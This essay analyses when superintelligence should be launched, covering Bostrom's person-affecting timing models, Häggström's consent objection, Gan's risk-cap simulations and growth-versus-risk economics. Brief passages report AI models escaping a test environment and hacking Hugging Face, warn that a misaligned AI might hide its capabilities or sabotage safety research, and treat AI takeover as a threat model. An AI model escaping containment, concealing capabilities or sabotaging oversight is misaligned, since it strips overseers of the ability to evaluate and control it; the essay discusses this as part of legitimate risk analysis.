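Bostrom thinks people's concerns for their relatives roughly cancel out. A grandmother might want a slower route for her grandchildren's sake, but the grandchildren might want a faster one for hers. This doesn't cover the wish for humanity to continue. Bostrom told a reader that this preference belongs in an analysis of existential risk, which he had set aside for possible later work.

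Even a moderate preference of this kind can change the result. Suppose a woman values humanity's survival as much as 10,000 extra years of her own life, and humanity would survive if nobody launched superintelligence. Launching with an extinction risk of x is worth (1 − x) × 11,400 years to her, compared with 10,040 if nobody launches. She breaks even at a risk of about 12 percent, or a little over 1 percent if she values humanity's survival at 100,000 years. She doesn't have to count trillions of possible people equally with those now alive to reach these answers.

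It is uncertain how many people share her priorities. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) found that most participants did not consider extinction uniquely bad when asked without further explanation, but more did when asked to consider the long-term consequences. One commenter in the forum discussion argued that people show little concern for distant generations in how they save, vote and have children. Another answered that people can care less about future generations than about themselves without being indifferent to extinction. The second argument seems right, but Bostrom's launch-or-never model assumes that people are indifferent to extinction.

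Another reader pointed out that, under the model, a 97 percent chance of killing everyone is equivalent to certainly killing 97 percent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the certain killing monstrous, yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should find the gamble worse, because it will probably leave no survivors to rebuild. Bostrom replied that killing a random group of people might differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the consequences were the same. He added that some people object to unequal outcomes, and only the certain killing leaves some people dead and others with very long lives. Both differences are real, but "allowing technology to progress" understates the seriousness of building a machine that one expects will probably kill everyone.

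One critic argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to risk everything on very uncertain hopes of immortality. The arithmetic supports this, since a generation with only a one-in-a-hundred chance of gaining 1,400 years could accept an almost 25 percent risk of extinction and still raise its life expectancy. If our ancestors had taken such gambles whenever they could, humanity would probably have died out.

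### Imposing the risk on other people

Häggström develops his demand for informed consent in his 2025 paper *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. He expects supporters of a fast launch to reply that people would consent if they understood their own interests, and he calls this reply paternalism. He doesn't reject all paternalism, but he won't accept a version that offers people long lives while carrying a 95 percent chance of killing everyone.

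Enforced delay also affects people without their consent. In the forum discussion, one supporter of faster AI compared a government that blocks medical progress to someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head while the patient dies. His opponent answered that the disease kills the patient, and failing to prevent a death is different from causing one. The supporter is right that someone who dies because a law delayed a cure suffers a real loss. But a government that stops a dangerous project also protects people who don't want to take the risk. A better comparison would be an official who stops a surgeon from trying an operation that could kill everyone in the city.

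A vote would not entirely solve the problem. Adults could approve a risk that also falls on children, who cannot give informed consent and usually lose the least by waiting. A majority could also vote for a delay that deprives older and sicker people of their only chance of a cure. If consent had to be unanimous, one person could block the launch and another could block the ban, leaving no permissible choice.

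### Whether governments should use this standard

Some critics think a government should not use the person-affecting view to decide this. One reader compared it to the outlook of someone who would kill others to stay alive, and pointed out that governments plan for nuclear waste hundreds of years ahead. Bostrom replied that governments usually act on an even narrower view, since they care relatively little about people in other countries. He also thinks "benefit existing citizens" describes their behaviour less badly than "benefit all possible people equally", because they spend far more on present comforts than on protecting future generations.

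That is probably true, but it describes what governments do, and they may be wrong. Governments can also put their own citizens first while regarding extinction as much worse than the deaths of everyone now alive. Bostrom doesn't claim that the person-affecting view is correct. He told critics that it might be one part of a more plausible ethical position, and that studying one part at a time is useful when ethics is complicated. His earlier work on existential risk examined the impersonal view in the same way.

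Häggström accuses Bostrom of preparing a "motte-and-bailey" defence, in which someone promotes a bold claim but retreats to a modest one under criticism. Here the bold claim would be that the world should hurry, and the modest one that hurrying follows from certain assumptions. When a forum reader predicted that people would quote the paper this way, Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. The paper states that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But it also concludes that surgery is the appropriate analogy for developing superintelligence, and that sentence omits the condition that only existing people count. A legislator who read only the conclusion could easily mistake a result about one ethical view for policy advice.

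## How long it is worth waiting

A heart patient who expects surgeons to improve has to weigh a safer operation next year against the chance of dying before then. Bostrom's launch-or-never calculation leaves out the option of waiting, but most of his paper is about it. He assumes that each year of safety research lowers the risk of a fatal launch while people keep dying of other causes, and looks for the launch date that gives existing people the longest expected life.

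### A rule for when to stop waiting

The timing model keeps the two death rates from the launch-or-never calculation. The yearly chance of dying before a launch, m0, is 1/40, and the yearly chance after a successful launch, m1, is 1/1,400. The model adds p0, the probability that a launch today would kill everyone, and r, the rate at which safety work reduces that probability. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. A launch after t years carries a risk of p0 × e^(−rt), and the best time to launch is

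t* = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch immediately.

The formula comes from comparing what a little more waiting gains with what it costs. Let p be the risk of launching now. Another year of safety work lowers that risk by about r × p, which raises a person's chance of getting the long life by the same amount. But the person has a chance m0 of dying during the year, and the launch they miss would have succeeded with probability 1 − p. Waiting therefore costs them a chance m0 × (1 − p) of the long life. They also get to live the extra year, which is worth m1 on this scale, because one year is 1/1,400 of the life they hope for. Gains and costs balance when

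r × p + m1 = m0 × (1 − p).

Solving this for p gives a simpler rule, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to

p* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r).

The formula for t* gives the time that the risk takes to fall from p0 to this level.

With safety progress of 10 percent a year, p* is about 19 percent. At that point another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points, and the harm from waiting would roughly cancel that benefit. If a launch today would carry a 50 percent risk, it takes about 9.4 years to reach 19 percent, and waiting that long raises average life expectancy from 700 years to about 910. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best wait is only about eight months and adds less than a year to a life expectancy of 1,120 years.

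Rerunning the model each year does not postpone the launch forever, because research done in the meantime lowers the risk. A reader of Bostrom's forum version had objected that nobody who followed the model would ever launch. The reader argued that if it favours a three-year delay today, it should favour another next year, when the new population also has 40 years left on average. In the 50 percent example, however, the risk falls to 45 percent after one year while the acceptable risk stays at 19 percent whoever is alive, so the remaining wait is 8.4 years.

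### Counting only humanity's survival

The answer changes greatly if the goal is for humanity to survive, regardless of how many people alive today live to see it. Suppose the yearly chance s that something other than AI destroys humanity before the launch is 0.1 percent. The probability of surviving both a wait of t years and a launch with risk p is e^(−st) × (1 − p). This is highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to s/(s + r), which is about 0.9 percent if safety progresses at the same rate r as before. The fall from 50 percent to that level takes about 38 years.

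The table compares the three launch dates. It is an illustrative calculation, and the figure for background extinction risk is an assumption.

| Launch date | Risk at launch | Life expectancy of people alive today | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 700 years | 50% |
| After 9.4 years | 19% | 910 years | 81% |
| After 38 years | 0.9% | 565 years | 95% |

If only the lifespans of existing people count, waiting 38 years is worse than launching now at a 50 percent risk, because about 60 percent of those people would die during the wait. But launching after 9.4 years gives up much of humanity's chance of survival, which is a large loss for someone who values only that.

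The acceptable risk differs about twentyfold between these standpoints, although the AI, the research and the starting risk are the same. The difference arises because an existing person has a 2.5 percent chance of dying in any year, while in this example humanity has a 0.1 percent chance of dying out. If the background extinction risk were instead 1 percent a year, the acceptable risk for humanity would be about 9 percent, roughly half the figure for existing people, and the wait would be about 17 years.

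Binder's 2021 model has the same structure, comparing a background risk of extinction with a one-time risk at launch. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the percentage growth in the chance of a successful launch exceeds the background risk. Binder also uses 10 percent safety progress and a 0.1 percent background risk as an example, and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Under any constant background risk, humanity would eventually die out if it never launched, so the model always favours launching at some point.

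Binder adds that a government may accept more risk than is good for humanity, because an enemy could destroy the government in a war that humanity would survive. For example, a government that put its own chance of destruction at 1 percent a year would launch at a risk of about 9 percent. Binder concludes that publishing a safety technique could increase the danger to humanity, since it might make a launch safe enough for a selfish government but far too risky for everyone else. This could happen only if someone more careful would otherwise have launched first or stopped the government. If the government was going to launch at 9 percent anyway, the technique would mainly make it launch sooner.

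Most people probably hold a view between these two standpoints. Another reader reran Bostrom's model on the assumption that existing people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With an initial risk of 20 percent and progress of 10 percent a year, the launch moved from eight months away to eleven years away, when the risk would be about 6 percent. The reader calls the method crude, and it fixes the size of the sacrifice regardless of what people would get for it. A tenth is also a lot to give up here, about 112 expected years, which is nearly three times what the average person has left today. But people do not have those years yet, and may give them up more readily than years they already expect to live.

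### Why fast and slow safety progress both favour an early launch

The table below gives Bostrom's best waiting times if a launch today would carry a 50 percent risk. Each column after "Basic model" adds an assumption to those in the column on its left.

| Yearly fall in risk | Basic model | 3% discount rate | Life twice as good after launch | Risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Launch now | Never launch | Launch now | Launch now |
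| 0.1% | Launch now | 142 years | Launch now | 1.9 years |
| 1% | Launch now | 29 years | Launch now | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |
| 99% | 12 months | 12 months | 11 months | 11 months |

If research removes 90 percent of the risk each year, it is worth waiting until the risk is down to about 1 percent, but this takes less than two years. If research removes only 1 percent of the risk each year, the first year of waiting lowers a 50 percent risk by half a percentage point. In the same year, each person has a 1.25 percent chance of dying and missing a launch that would have succeeded, so the wait is not worth it. The longest waits in the basic model come from slow progress combined with a very high initial risk. At 95 percent risk and 1 percent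 progress, the best wait is about 31 years. (Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years for this case, an error that a reader found and that the formula confirms.)

The result for slow progress is strange as advice, because it means that people should hurry to launch a very dangerous AI when they have little idea how to make it safer. It follows from counting only the lifespans of people alive today, who won't live long enough to benefit from slow research. Humanity as a whole can wait longer, and with 1 percent progress and the same 0.1 percent background risk, the best wait for its survival would be about 170 years. Slow progress would also be a good reason to try a different kind of AI, an option these models leave out.

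A discount rate reduces the value of the centuries that a successful launch would bring but preserves most of the value of the next few decades, so there is less reason to risk those decades on an early launch. Discounting adds the rate ρ to the denominator of the formula for p*, making it m0 + ρ + r. At 10 percent progress, this lengthens the wait by only two years. With slower progress, it can turn an immediate launch into a wait of 29 or 142 years. For people alive today, a 142-year wait is practically the same as never launching, since hardly any of them would survive it.

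If life after the launch is also twice as good, people have more reason to hurry, and at 10 percent progress the wait drops to 6.7 years. Discounting now shortens the wait instead of lengthening it. Without discounting, the wait would be 9.2 years, because patient people mind less about postponing a better life. With 10 percent progress and a 3 percent discount rate, an immediate launch is never best if the risk is above about 34 percent, however good life afterward would be. Above that level, a year of research improves the chance of reaching the better life enough to outweigh the losses from a year of deaths and discounting.

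Bostrom also allows for risk aversion, with each additional year of life worth less than the one before. At 10 percent progress, this raises the wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years and lowers the risk at launch from about 25 percent to 21 percent, which many people would still find very high for a calculation meant to be cautious.

Bostrom considers the basic pattern robust because these adjustments change the launch date without overturning the pattern. This is true if research removes at least 10 percent of the risk each year, since all four versions then give waits of between one and about eleven years. With slower progress, they range from launching now to never launching. Using his models for a real decision requires knowing how quickly safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe. Nobody has measured this rate, and two informed people could easily disagree about it by a factor of ten. Bostrom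 doesn't claim to know it either, and says that some of the rates he tries may be unrealistically extreme.

### Swift to harbour, slow to berth

Safety research probably won't progress at a constant rate, so Bostrom divides the time before launch into two phases. In Phase 1, nobody can build AGI yet, and researchers study weaker systems without knowing how AGI will be designed. Phase 2 begins when AGI is ready and lasts as long as its developers delay launching it. They can then test the actual system under controlled conditions, look for ways it might fail, and use it to help with safety research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress early in Phase 2, which he calls a "safety windfall", followed by diminishing returns as researchers solve the easier problems.

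In his scenarios, Phase 1 research removes 5 or 10 percent of the risk per year. Once AGI exists and Phase 2 begins, the rate rises to 70 percent a year for about three and a half months, then drops to 25 percent for a year. It then falls to 5 or 10 percent for five years and to 2 percent after that. The first 1.3 years of Phase 2 therefore cut the risk almost in half, for example from 50 to 26 percent. At 5 percent a year, the same reduction would take nearly 13 years.

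These assumptions favour a short pause after AGI exists. If AGI were available now, the best pause in Bostrom's first scenario would be between three and four months at a risk of 5 percent, 1.3 years at 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years at 80 percent. Bostrom also considers whether developers should shorten Phase 1, using an example in which AGI is due in five years, a launch today would carry a 50 percent risk, and Phase 1 research removes 5 percent of that risk per year. The best plan for existing people would be to skip Phase 1 entirely, if that were possible, and pause for 1.3 years before launching, a strategy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They would then face a risk of 26 percent. If they let Phase 1 run its course and then paused for the same time, the risk would be 20 percent, but they would wait five years longer.

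The recommended pauses largely follow from the assumed phases. The bursts of research end 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years into Phase 2. In 32 of the 44 cases that call for a pause in Bostrom's main table of scenarios, the pause ends exactly at one of those times. The calculation shows that people should stop waiting when research becomes much less productive. But it provides no evidence that the productive period will last about a year, because Bostrom chose that figure.

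The pause is also short because Bostrom counts only existing people. If the goal were instead humanity's survival, with a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, it would be worth waiting until the risk from AGI fell below 5 percent, even if research removed only 2 percent of that risk annually. In the scenario where AGI is due in five years, this illustrative calculation gives a pause of about 66 years after AGI. There would also be no reason to hurry through Phase 1, because research is more productive then than at the end of the pause. Someone who cares mainly about future generations could therefore accept all of Bostrom's assumptions about the safety windfall and still reject "swift to harbor".

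Bostrom also tests what happens if ordinary death rates change when AGI becomes available. If advanced but limited AI doubled the death rate, the best pause at a 20 percent risk in the first scenario would fall from 1.3 years to under seven months. If a medical breakthrough instead reduced the death rate to 1 in 1,400, the best pause at a 50 percent risk would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to about 15 years with a discount rate of 1.5 instead of 3 percent. So even if almost no one died during the pause, people who discount the future and expect a better life after the launch would eventually prefer to launch.

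### Whether the system is safe to study

Pausing after AGI is built works best if the danger comes from releasing the system and researchers can study it safely before then. A reader of Bostrom's paper called this the "Tokyo Drift strategy", comparing it to speeding towards a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last second. OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so an AI can cause harm without being released. A much more capable system might do far worse during testing, or might sabotage the safety research it was supposed to help with.

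Suppose that launching AGI immediately would carry a 20 percent risk. On Bostrom's assumptions, 1.3 years of research with AGI available to study would lower this to about 10 percent. The same amount of research before AGI exists, at the ordinary 5 percent rate, would lower it only to about 19 percent. The late pause is therefore better if studying AGI is harmless, but it loses its advantage if the study has about a 9 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. People who think they can contain AGI will put the chance well below 9 percent, unlike those who expect it to escape.

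One response is to pause slightly earlier. Kokotajlo's Plan A stops at AI about as capable as the best human experts, which he thinks people could still control, and uses it for alignment research. Bostrom imagines researchers raising a system's capabilities slowly, and would ideally pause before developers scale it up fully. Both think some of the best safety research will need very capable AI, but Kokotajlo wants to spend years on it, while the best length in Bostrom's models is often months. Pausing earlier means studying a weaker system, which is safer, but researchers may learn less from it about the superintelligence they will eventually have to trust.

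Developers also have to notice when they have reached the stopping point. In a podcast interview, Amodei said that if his company had a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", everyone there would know it. Häggström disagrees, because a misaligned AI that understood its situation might hide how capable it was. He cites growing evidence, some of it from Anthropic's research, that current models are beginning to show such awareness. If he is right, a company's tests could underestimate its system, and the company could continue past the point where it meant to pause. Planning to pause earlier leaves more room for this error.

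### Whether competitors would leave time for it

Bostrom thinks it may be easier to choose how long to pause before deploying AGI than to choose when it arrives. The arrival date depends on how hard the technical problem is and on investment driven by intense competition, whereas company leaders or policymakers might deliberately decide when to deploy. But once one company built AGI, its rivals would know it was possible and expect to have it soon, so they might race even harder. Each month it waited, the first company would also be holding back the most valuable product in its history.

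Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator, and it is unlikely to become permanent because it ends when a competitor catches up. However, he concedes that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is only a few months. On his assumptions, a three-month pause at the start of Phase 2 would cut the risk by about a quarter, for example from 20 to 15 percent. But it would use up all of a three-month lead, and the next company might launch its own system without taking the same precautions.

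A longer pause would therefore need a government to hold back all the companies in its country, or several governments to act together. If the United States is four to eight months ahead of China, as the AI Futures Project estimates, American companies pausing together could cut the risk by 31 to 37 percent before they lost that lead. Their pause would still be shorter than the 1.3 years that Bostrom's scenarios often favour. Bostrom thinks that if the two countries were level, they might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle. He is more wary of a long government moratorium or an international ban, which he fears could outlast its purpose.

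Supporters of an earlier pause can argue that governments should slow development while they still have time to organise it, even if each month of research achieves less. Bostrom replies that if people pause too early and see no benefit, they may be less willing to pause later, when it would help more. His argument assumes there will be a later chance to pause. If companies could go from today's models to superintelligence within a year or two, governments that wait for the ideal moment might never pause.

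Governments can prepare for a late pause without stopping development now. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, William MacAskill called the option of slowing AI down later "extremely valuable". Creating that option takes time. Scott Alexander expects that the equipment for verifying an international agreement will take another one or two years to develop. A critic of the AI Futures Project's proposals thought that a new American law, with an agency and detailed rules, could take four to six years. A government that began this work only when AGI arrived would probably miss most of the 1.3 years in which Bostrom expects safety research to achieve the most.

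## When slowing down adds risk and when it removes it

Bostrom's timing models put all the danger from AI into a single launch, so people face only the ordinary risks of life while they wait. But AI can also do harm before its launch, as the Hugging Face attack showed. If every month with a powerful model is dangerous, a slower route prolongs the danger, and it is safer only if people use the extra time to make later models less dangerous.

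### Danger that builds up during development

The economist Li Gan models this in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a working paper from November 2026. The catastrophe he considers is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. His model covers the takeoff period in the AI Futures Project's example, from fully automated coding to AI that dominates top human experts. State risk builds up while an AI system of a given capability is in use, and step risk comes from each advance to a stronger system.

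Without any safety knowledge, the total danger is

H = ∫ h(F) t′(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF.

F is capability, which runs from 0 to 1 over the period. At each level of capability, h(F) is the state risk per month, and t′(F) is the time spent at that level per unit of capability. k(F) is the step risk per unit of capability gained. Slower development increases t′(F) and therefore the first integral, but leaves the second unchanged. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

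In this invented example, AI passes through ten levels of capability. Each month at any level adds 0.01 to H, and each step up adds 0.02. At one month per level, H is 0.30, which means a 26 percent chance of catastrophe. At two months per level, H is 0.40 and the chance is 33 percent. The slower route is safer only if researchers use the extra ten months to reduce its H by more than a quarter.

In Gan's model, safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both kinds of risk, and what researchers learn from one AI model also protects later ones. Safety productivity is how much catastrophe risk a given amount of this research removes.

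### Numbers that went in and numbers that came out

Gan takes his main inputs from the AI Futures Project. They are its illustrative figures of 18 months and a 75 percent risk at full speed, or about 40 percent under a risk cap, and its estimate that a rival would need a year to catch up. The model provides no evidence that these inputs are right. Gan also assumes that computing power doubles every six months, that state and step risk are equal at full speed, and that three quarters of the danger falls in the upper half of the capability range, which AI crosses in the last three months.

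Nobody has measured safety productivity in terms of catastrophe risk. Anthropic's models did far better than two human researchers on one safety problem, but no one can convert that result into a reduction in catastrophe risk. Gan therefore infers productivity from the fall from 75 to 40 percent, assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would produce it. On that assumption, each month of research at its usual share of computing power removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. This "fitted productivity" depends heavily on the AI Futures Project's guess of 40 percent. With a guess of 60 percent, it would be less than half as high.

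The table shows what happens in the scenario under several rules for American companies. Gan sets each rule so that it delays AI by up to a year if research is as productive as he assumes. He adjusts the underlying danger so that full speed carries a 75 percent risk in both columns.

| Rule | Chance of catastrophe at the fitted productivity | Chance if safety research achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|
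| Full speed | 75% | 75% |
| Minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research | 16% | 80% |
| Early 12-month pause, with capability computing moved to safety research | 20% | 70% |
| 21-month lag before companies may use a model in AI research | 68% | 92% |
| Risk cap that slows companies only when they reach it | 64.5% | Development never finishes |

If safety research achieves nothing, minimum shares make AI more dangerous because companies spend longer at every level of capability. The lag is worse because much of the time it adds comes near the end, when models are most dangerous. The early pause still helps a little, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the company then passes through the dangerous levels faster. But Gan assumes that step risk per month rises only in proportion to speed. If it rose faster, catching up after a pause could add danger.

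The AI Futures Project prefers a risk cap, but the cap does badly in this scenario. Gan's simulated cap has no effect until a company reaches the limit, which happens late, so the company has done little extra safety research by then. Gan points out that a company could also meet a cap by doing more safety research instead of slowing down, so his result counts against only one way of applying a cap. The result also depends on how the simulation models safety research. In a version where safety research speeds up as computing power grows, the same cap leaves a risk of about 1 percent, the lowest of any rule he tests.

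A cap can also raise the risk. If research is only a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, his cap delays AI by up to 52 months and raises the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 95 percent. The danger each month is lower, but it lasts years longer. At half the assumed productivity, whether the cap helps depends on how Gan sets the underlying danger. The cap raises the risk to 82 percent if full speed still carries a 75 percent risk, but lowers it to 88 percent if weaker research has raised the risk at full speed to 94 percent.

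Computing power for safety research also has to be taken from other uses. Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. The second option slows the frontier, which gives researchers more time to prepare for each level of capability but also prolongs the state risk at that level.

### An early month or a late one

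Gan weighs the gains and costs of another month's delay much as Bostrom does. The net benefit is approximately

m × A − w,

where A is the danger still ahead, m is the fraction of it that a month of research removes, and w is the state risk of the current model over the month. At the start, A is 1.386, which corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The current model is still fairly safe, so w is only about 0.002. With m at 0.086, the month lowers H by about 0.117.

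Pausing is worth less in later months because more of the danger has already passed and waiting with the current model is more dangerous. At the usual level of safety research, the benefit of pausing becomes negative at month 15.9 of the 18. Moving the computing power for capability research to safety research during the pause delays this only to month 16.7.

Bostrom and the AI Futures Project both prefer to slow down late, when researchers can study stronger AI and get its help. They have less confidence than Gan that research on weak models can substitute for research on strong ones. His basic scenario assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout and that everything researchers learn from an early model still protects later ones.

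Gan also tests less favourable assumptions for a 12-month pause. If research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, the pause should still start immediately. If half the early knowledge is useless by the end, the best start is in month 2, but waiting gains almost nothing. If both are true, the best start is month 9.2, which leaves a 27 percent risk, compared with 30 percent for an immediate start.

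Bostrom assumes a much larger jump in research productivity. In his scenarios, research just after AGI arrives reduces risk at 11 to 23 times the earlier rate. Under Gan's formula, an extra month around month 15 is worth more than one at the start if research has become about twice as productive by then. Bostrom's figures therefore support a short late pause even if no early knowledge is lost. But his basic model includes no danger from AGI while its developers hold it back for study, which is when state risk is highest in Gan's scenario.

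### Promising both a risk limit and a deadline

A government that wants to cap risk without losing its lead must keep the monthly risk below a limit and ensure that AI reaches each level of capability no more than 12 months late. In Gan's scenario, the limit is about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies.

If researchers had learned nothing about safety by the end of the period, the state risk of the strongest model would be about 57 times the combined limit. Reducing it to the limit would take 5.8 halvings. With all computing power devoted to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months at the fitted productivity, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, the 18 at full speed plus 12 more. If productivity were below about 0.57 of the fitted value (17.2/30), no schedule could meet the deadline. A government that cannot rule out such low productivity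 therefore cannot guarantee both promises.

Gan finds one plan that keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. He calls it "learn-then-replay", and it has two stages:

1. For 12 months, the company puts all its computing power into safety research and does not make its AI more capable.
2. It then follows the full-speed timetable, a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled, so capability research that would have taken 50 percent of it now takes 12.5 percent. Safety research gets the rest.

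This plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe at a productivity of 0.69 and a 2 percent chance at the fitted productivity. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, and they receive no services for the first 30 months. The company would have no income from customers during that time, yet Gan assumes that its computing power keeps doubling every six months, so someone else would have to pay for that growth.

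Better evidence about productivity would reduce the services customers lose under the plan. If a government knew that productivity was at least the fitted value, it could let a company learn for 7.5 months and then resume serving customers while the company replayed the timetable. Customers would lose 4.1 percent of five-year services, and the remaining risk at the fitted productivity would again be 8 percent. But the original plan depends on early research staying useful. If half of that knowledge were lost by the end, the plan would need productivity slightly above the fitted value. Gan's results don't settle whether any plan would work if productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69.

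If the risk stayed at the monthly limit for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would still reach 77 percent. The learn-then-replay plan is much safer because its risk stays well below the limit for most of that time.

Gan says that the scenario's magnitudes are judgments, not estimates. He also reruns it with a 36-month full-speed period, which would extend the company's time without serving customers to 48 months. The productivity thresholds fall only slightly, to 0.50 and 0.59, but the loss of five-year services rises from 13 to 43 percent.

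### How much extinction risk growth is worth

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Chad Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept for faster economic growth. According to the newsletter post *AI acceleration*, his answer is that people who care a lot about risk should be very cautious, and that even infinite wealth might not justify risking extinction. Extra income matters less as people get richer, while they have more to lose by dying.

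A simple calculation with invented figures shows how this works. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. If people stop, they keep what they have gained and the risk ends. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Continuing is worthwhile as long as

growth rate > extinction risk × v.

People should therefore stop when v reaches 10. Suppose it starts at 5. If every doubling of consumption is equally valuable, v rises slowly and people continue for 50 years. Consumption grows 148-fold, and the total risk of extinction is 39 percent. If each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, they stop after six years. Consumption is then 83 percent higher, and the total risk is 6 percent. So the acceptable risk depends greatly on how much people value becoming richer once they are well off.

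Jones makes an exception if AI could help people live longer, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra income does. Bostrom's high break-even risks for existing people rely on the same kind of benefit.

Jones's model is more useful for deciding how far to go than how fast. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) point out in *Existential Risk and Growth* that it assigns a fixed risk to each proportional advance in technology, whatever its speed, so the total risk is the same whether we reach the stopping point sooner or later.

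### The time of perils

Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner question whether it would be safe to stop developing technology, since nuclear weapons and the ability to engineer diseases would still exist. Carl Sagan and others have argued that humanity is living through a "time of perils", in which it can destroy itself but has not yet made itself safe. If so, getting through this period faster would reduce the time spent in danger.

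In the first model, the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. A world that stays at one level faces the same risk every year, so a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. If technology advances twice as fast, people spend half as long at each dangerous level. This lowers the overall chance of catastrophe only if the yearly risk eventually falls towards zero, fast enough for the total over time to remain finite. Otherwise, a catastrophe is certain at any constant speed, and going faster may only bring it forward.

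In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second model, risk first rises with technology and then falls, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve". Some economists think pollution follows a similar curve as income rises. Risk eventually falls because a richer society gains less from further consumption and has more to lose, so it is willing to spend more on safety. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if each doubling of consumption is worth less than the one before, and if safety spending is effective enough to offset more dangerous technology without making people poorer.

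In one simulation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set today's risk of catastrophe at about 0.1 percent a year and choose values that make it peak about 25 years from now. Under these assumptions, humanity has about a 65 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe indefinitely. A sudden ten-year jump in all technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

According to *Summary*, a forum post about the philosopher David Thorstad's work, he considered an earlier version the best argument for the time of perils. But he objected that it attributed the danger to consumption, when new technology was the more plausible cause. The current version addresses this objection by making technology itself raise the risk. It still assumes that governments balance consumption and safety as well as possible. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad enough policy could reverse their conclusion,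 and they cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that actual policy is far from this ideal.

In the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask which growth rate minimizes total risk. They find that this rate is "typically positive and may easily be high". Faster growth makes people both richer and safer up to that rate, but beyond it there can be a tradeoff between wealth and safety. In *Strategy* (2026), the business newsletter 2PM takes the paper to mean that a pause only prolongs exposure to danger without reducing it. That reading goes too far, because a passage quoted in the same article allows that faster growth could make each advance more dangerous.

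### When AI is the main danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result concerns technology as a whole. Speeding up AI alone could give people less time to prepare for each new system, while vaccines, laws and safety methods improve at their old pace. In the paper's mathematical example of this, technology makes the world more dangerous as it advances, while protection improves on a fixed schedule. Humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely at the original speed, but if technology accelerates enough, the danger outgrows the protection and that chance falls to zero.

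The step risk of AI may also depend on how fast companies develop it. Suppose that doubling the speed multiplies the danger per month by 2^ζ. Development takes half as long, so the total danger is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, as in Jones's model, speed doesn't change the total. Doubling the speed doubles the total danger if ζ is 2 and lowers it by 29 percent if ζ is one half. A ζ above 1 is plausible for AI if the same number of safety researchers have to test twice as many new systems in the same time.

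Better safety policy can make acceleration less harmful, because a government that sees several dangerous projects at once has more reason to pay for protection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example is wastewater monitoring, which can detect a new disease whichever laboratory it came from. But they recognise that some safeguards have to be bought separately for each project, and much of the testing of AI models is probably like that.

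The simulation also suggests that the gain from speed might be small, since a ten-year jump in all technology multiplies the chance of survival by about 1.011. If rushing AI to get that jump added more than about a 1.1 percent chance of catastrophe, humanity would be worse off. The gain would be larger if present dangers were worse than 0.1 percent a year. Still, anyone who accepts these figures and thinks haste could add several percentage points to the risk from AI should prefer to go slower.

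A commenter in the forum discussion *leopold aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* argued that stagnation might be better if risk is low now and the coming peak in risk is high enough. At a constant 0.1 percent a year, the chance of a catastrophe would take about 700 years to reach 50 percent, so if developing AI soon carried a 50 percent risk, stopping would be safer for the first seven centuries. Most supporters of a slowdown want a much shorter delay. At the same annual rate, a delay of ten or twenty years would add only a 1 or 2 percent risk of catastrophe from other causes.

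The time of perils argument also relies on people becoming rich enough to demand more safety before it is too late. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, that takes decades, whereas the AI Futures Project's example of a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months. At that speed, people might not have time to demand more safety as they get richer, and they could not do so after an AI takeover. Governments can pay for protection sooner. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, concludes that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies substantial spending on AI safety.

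Governments could also slow the development of the most capable AI while allowing vaccines, safer energy and ordinary software to advance. This would preserve much of the protection that Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect from growth, unless that growth depended mainly on frontier AI. Progress in making AI itself safer would still depend on how productive safety research was.

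## Whether a slow or constrained route could itself be an existential catastrophe

Slowing only the most capable AI might preserve most of the benefits of other technology, but a slowdown that never ended would deny people whatever superintelligence could add. This could be the permanent stagnation that Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe.

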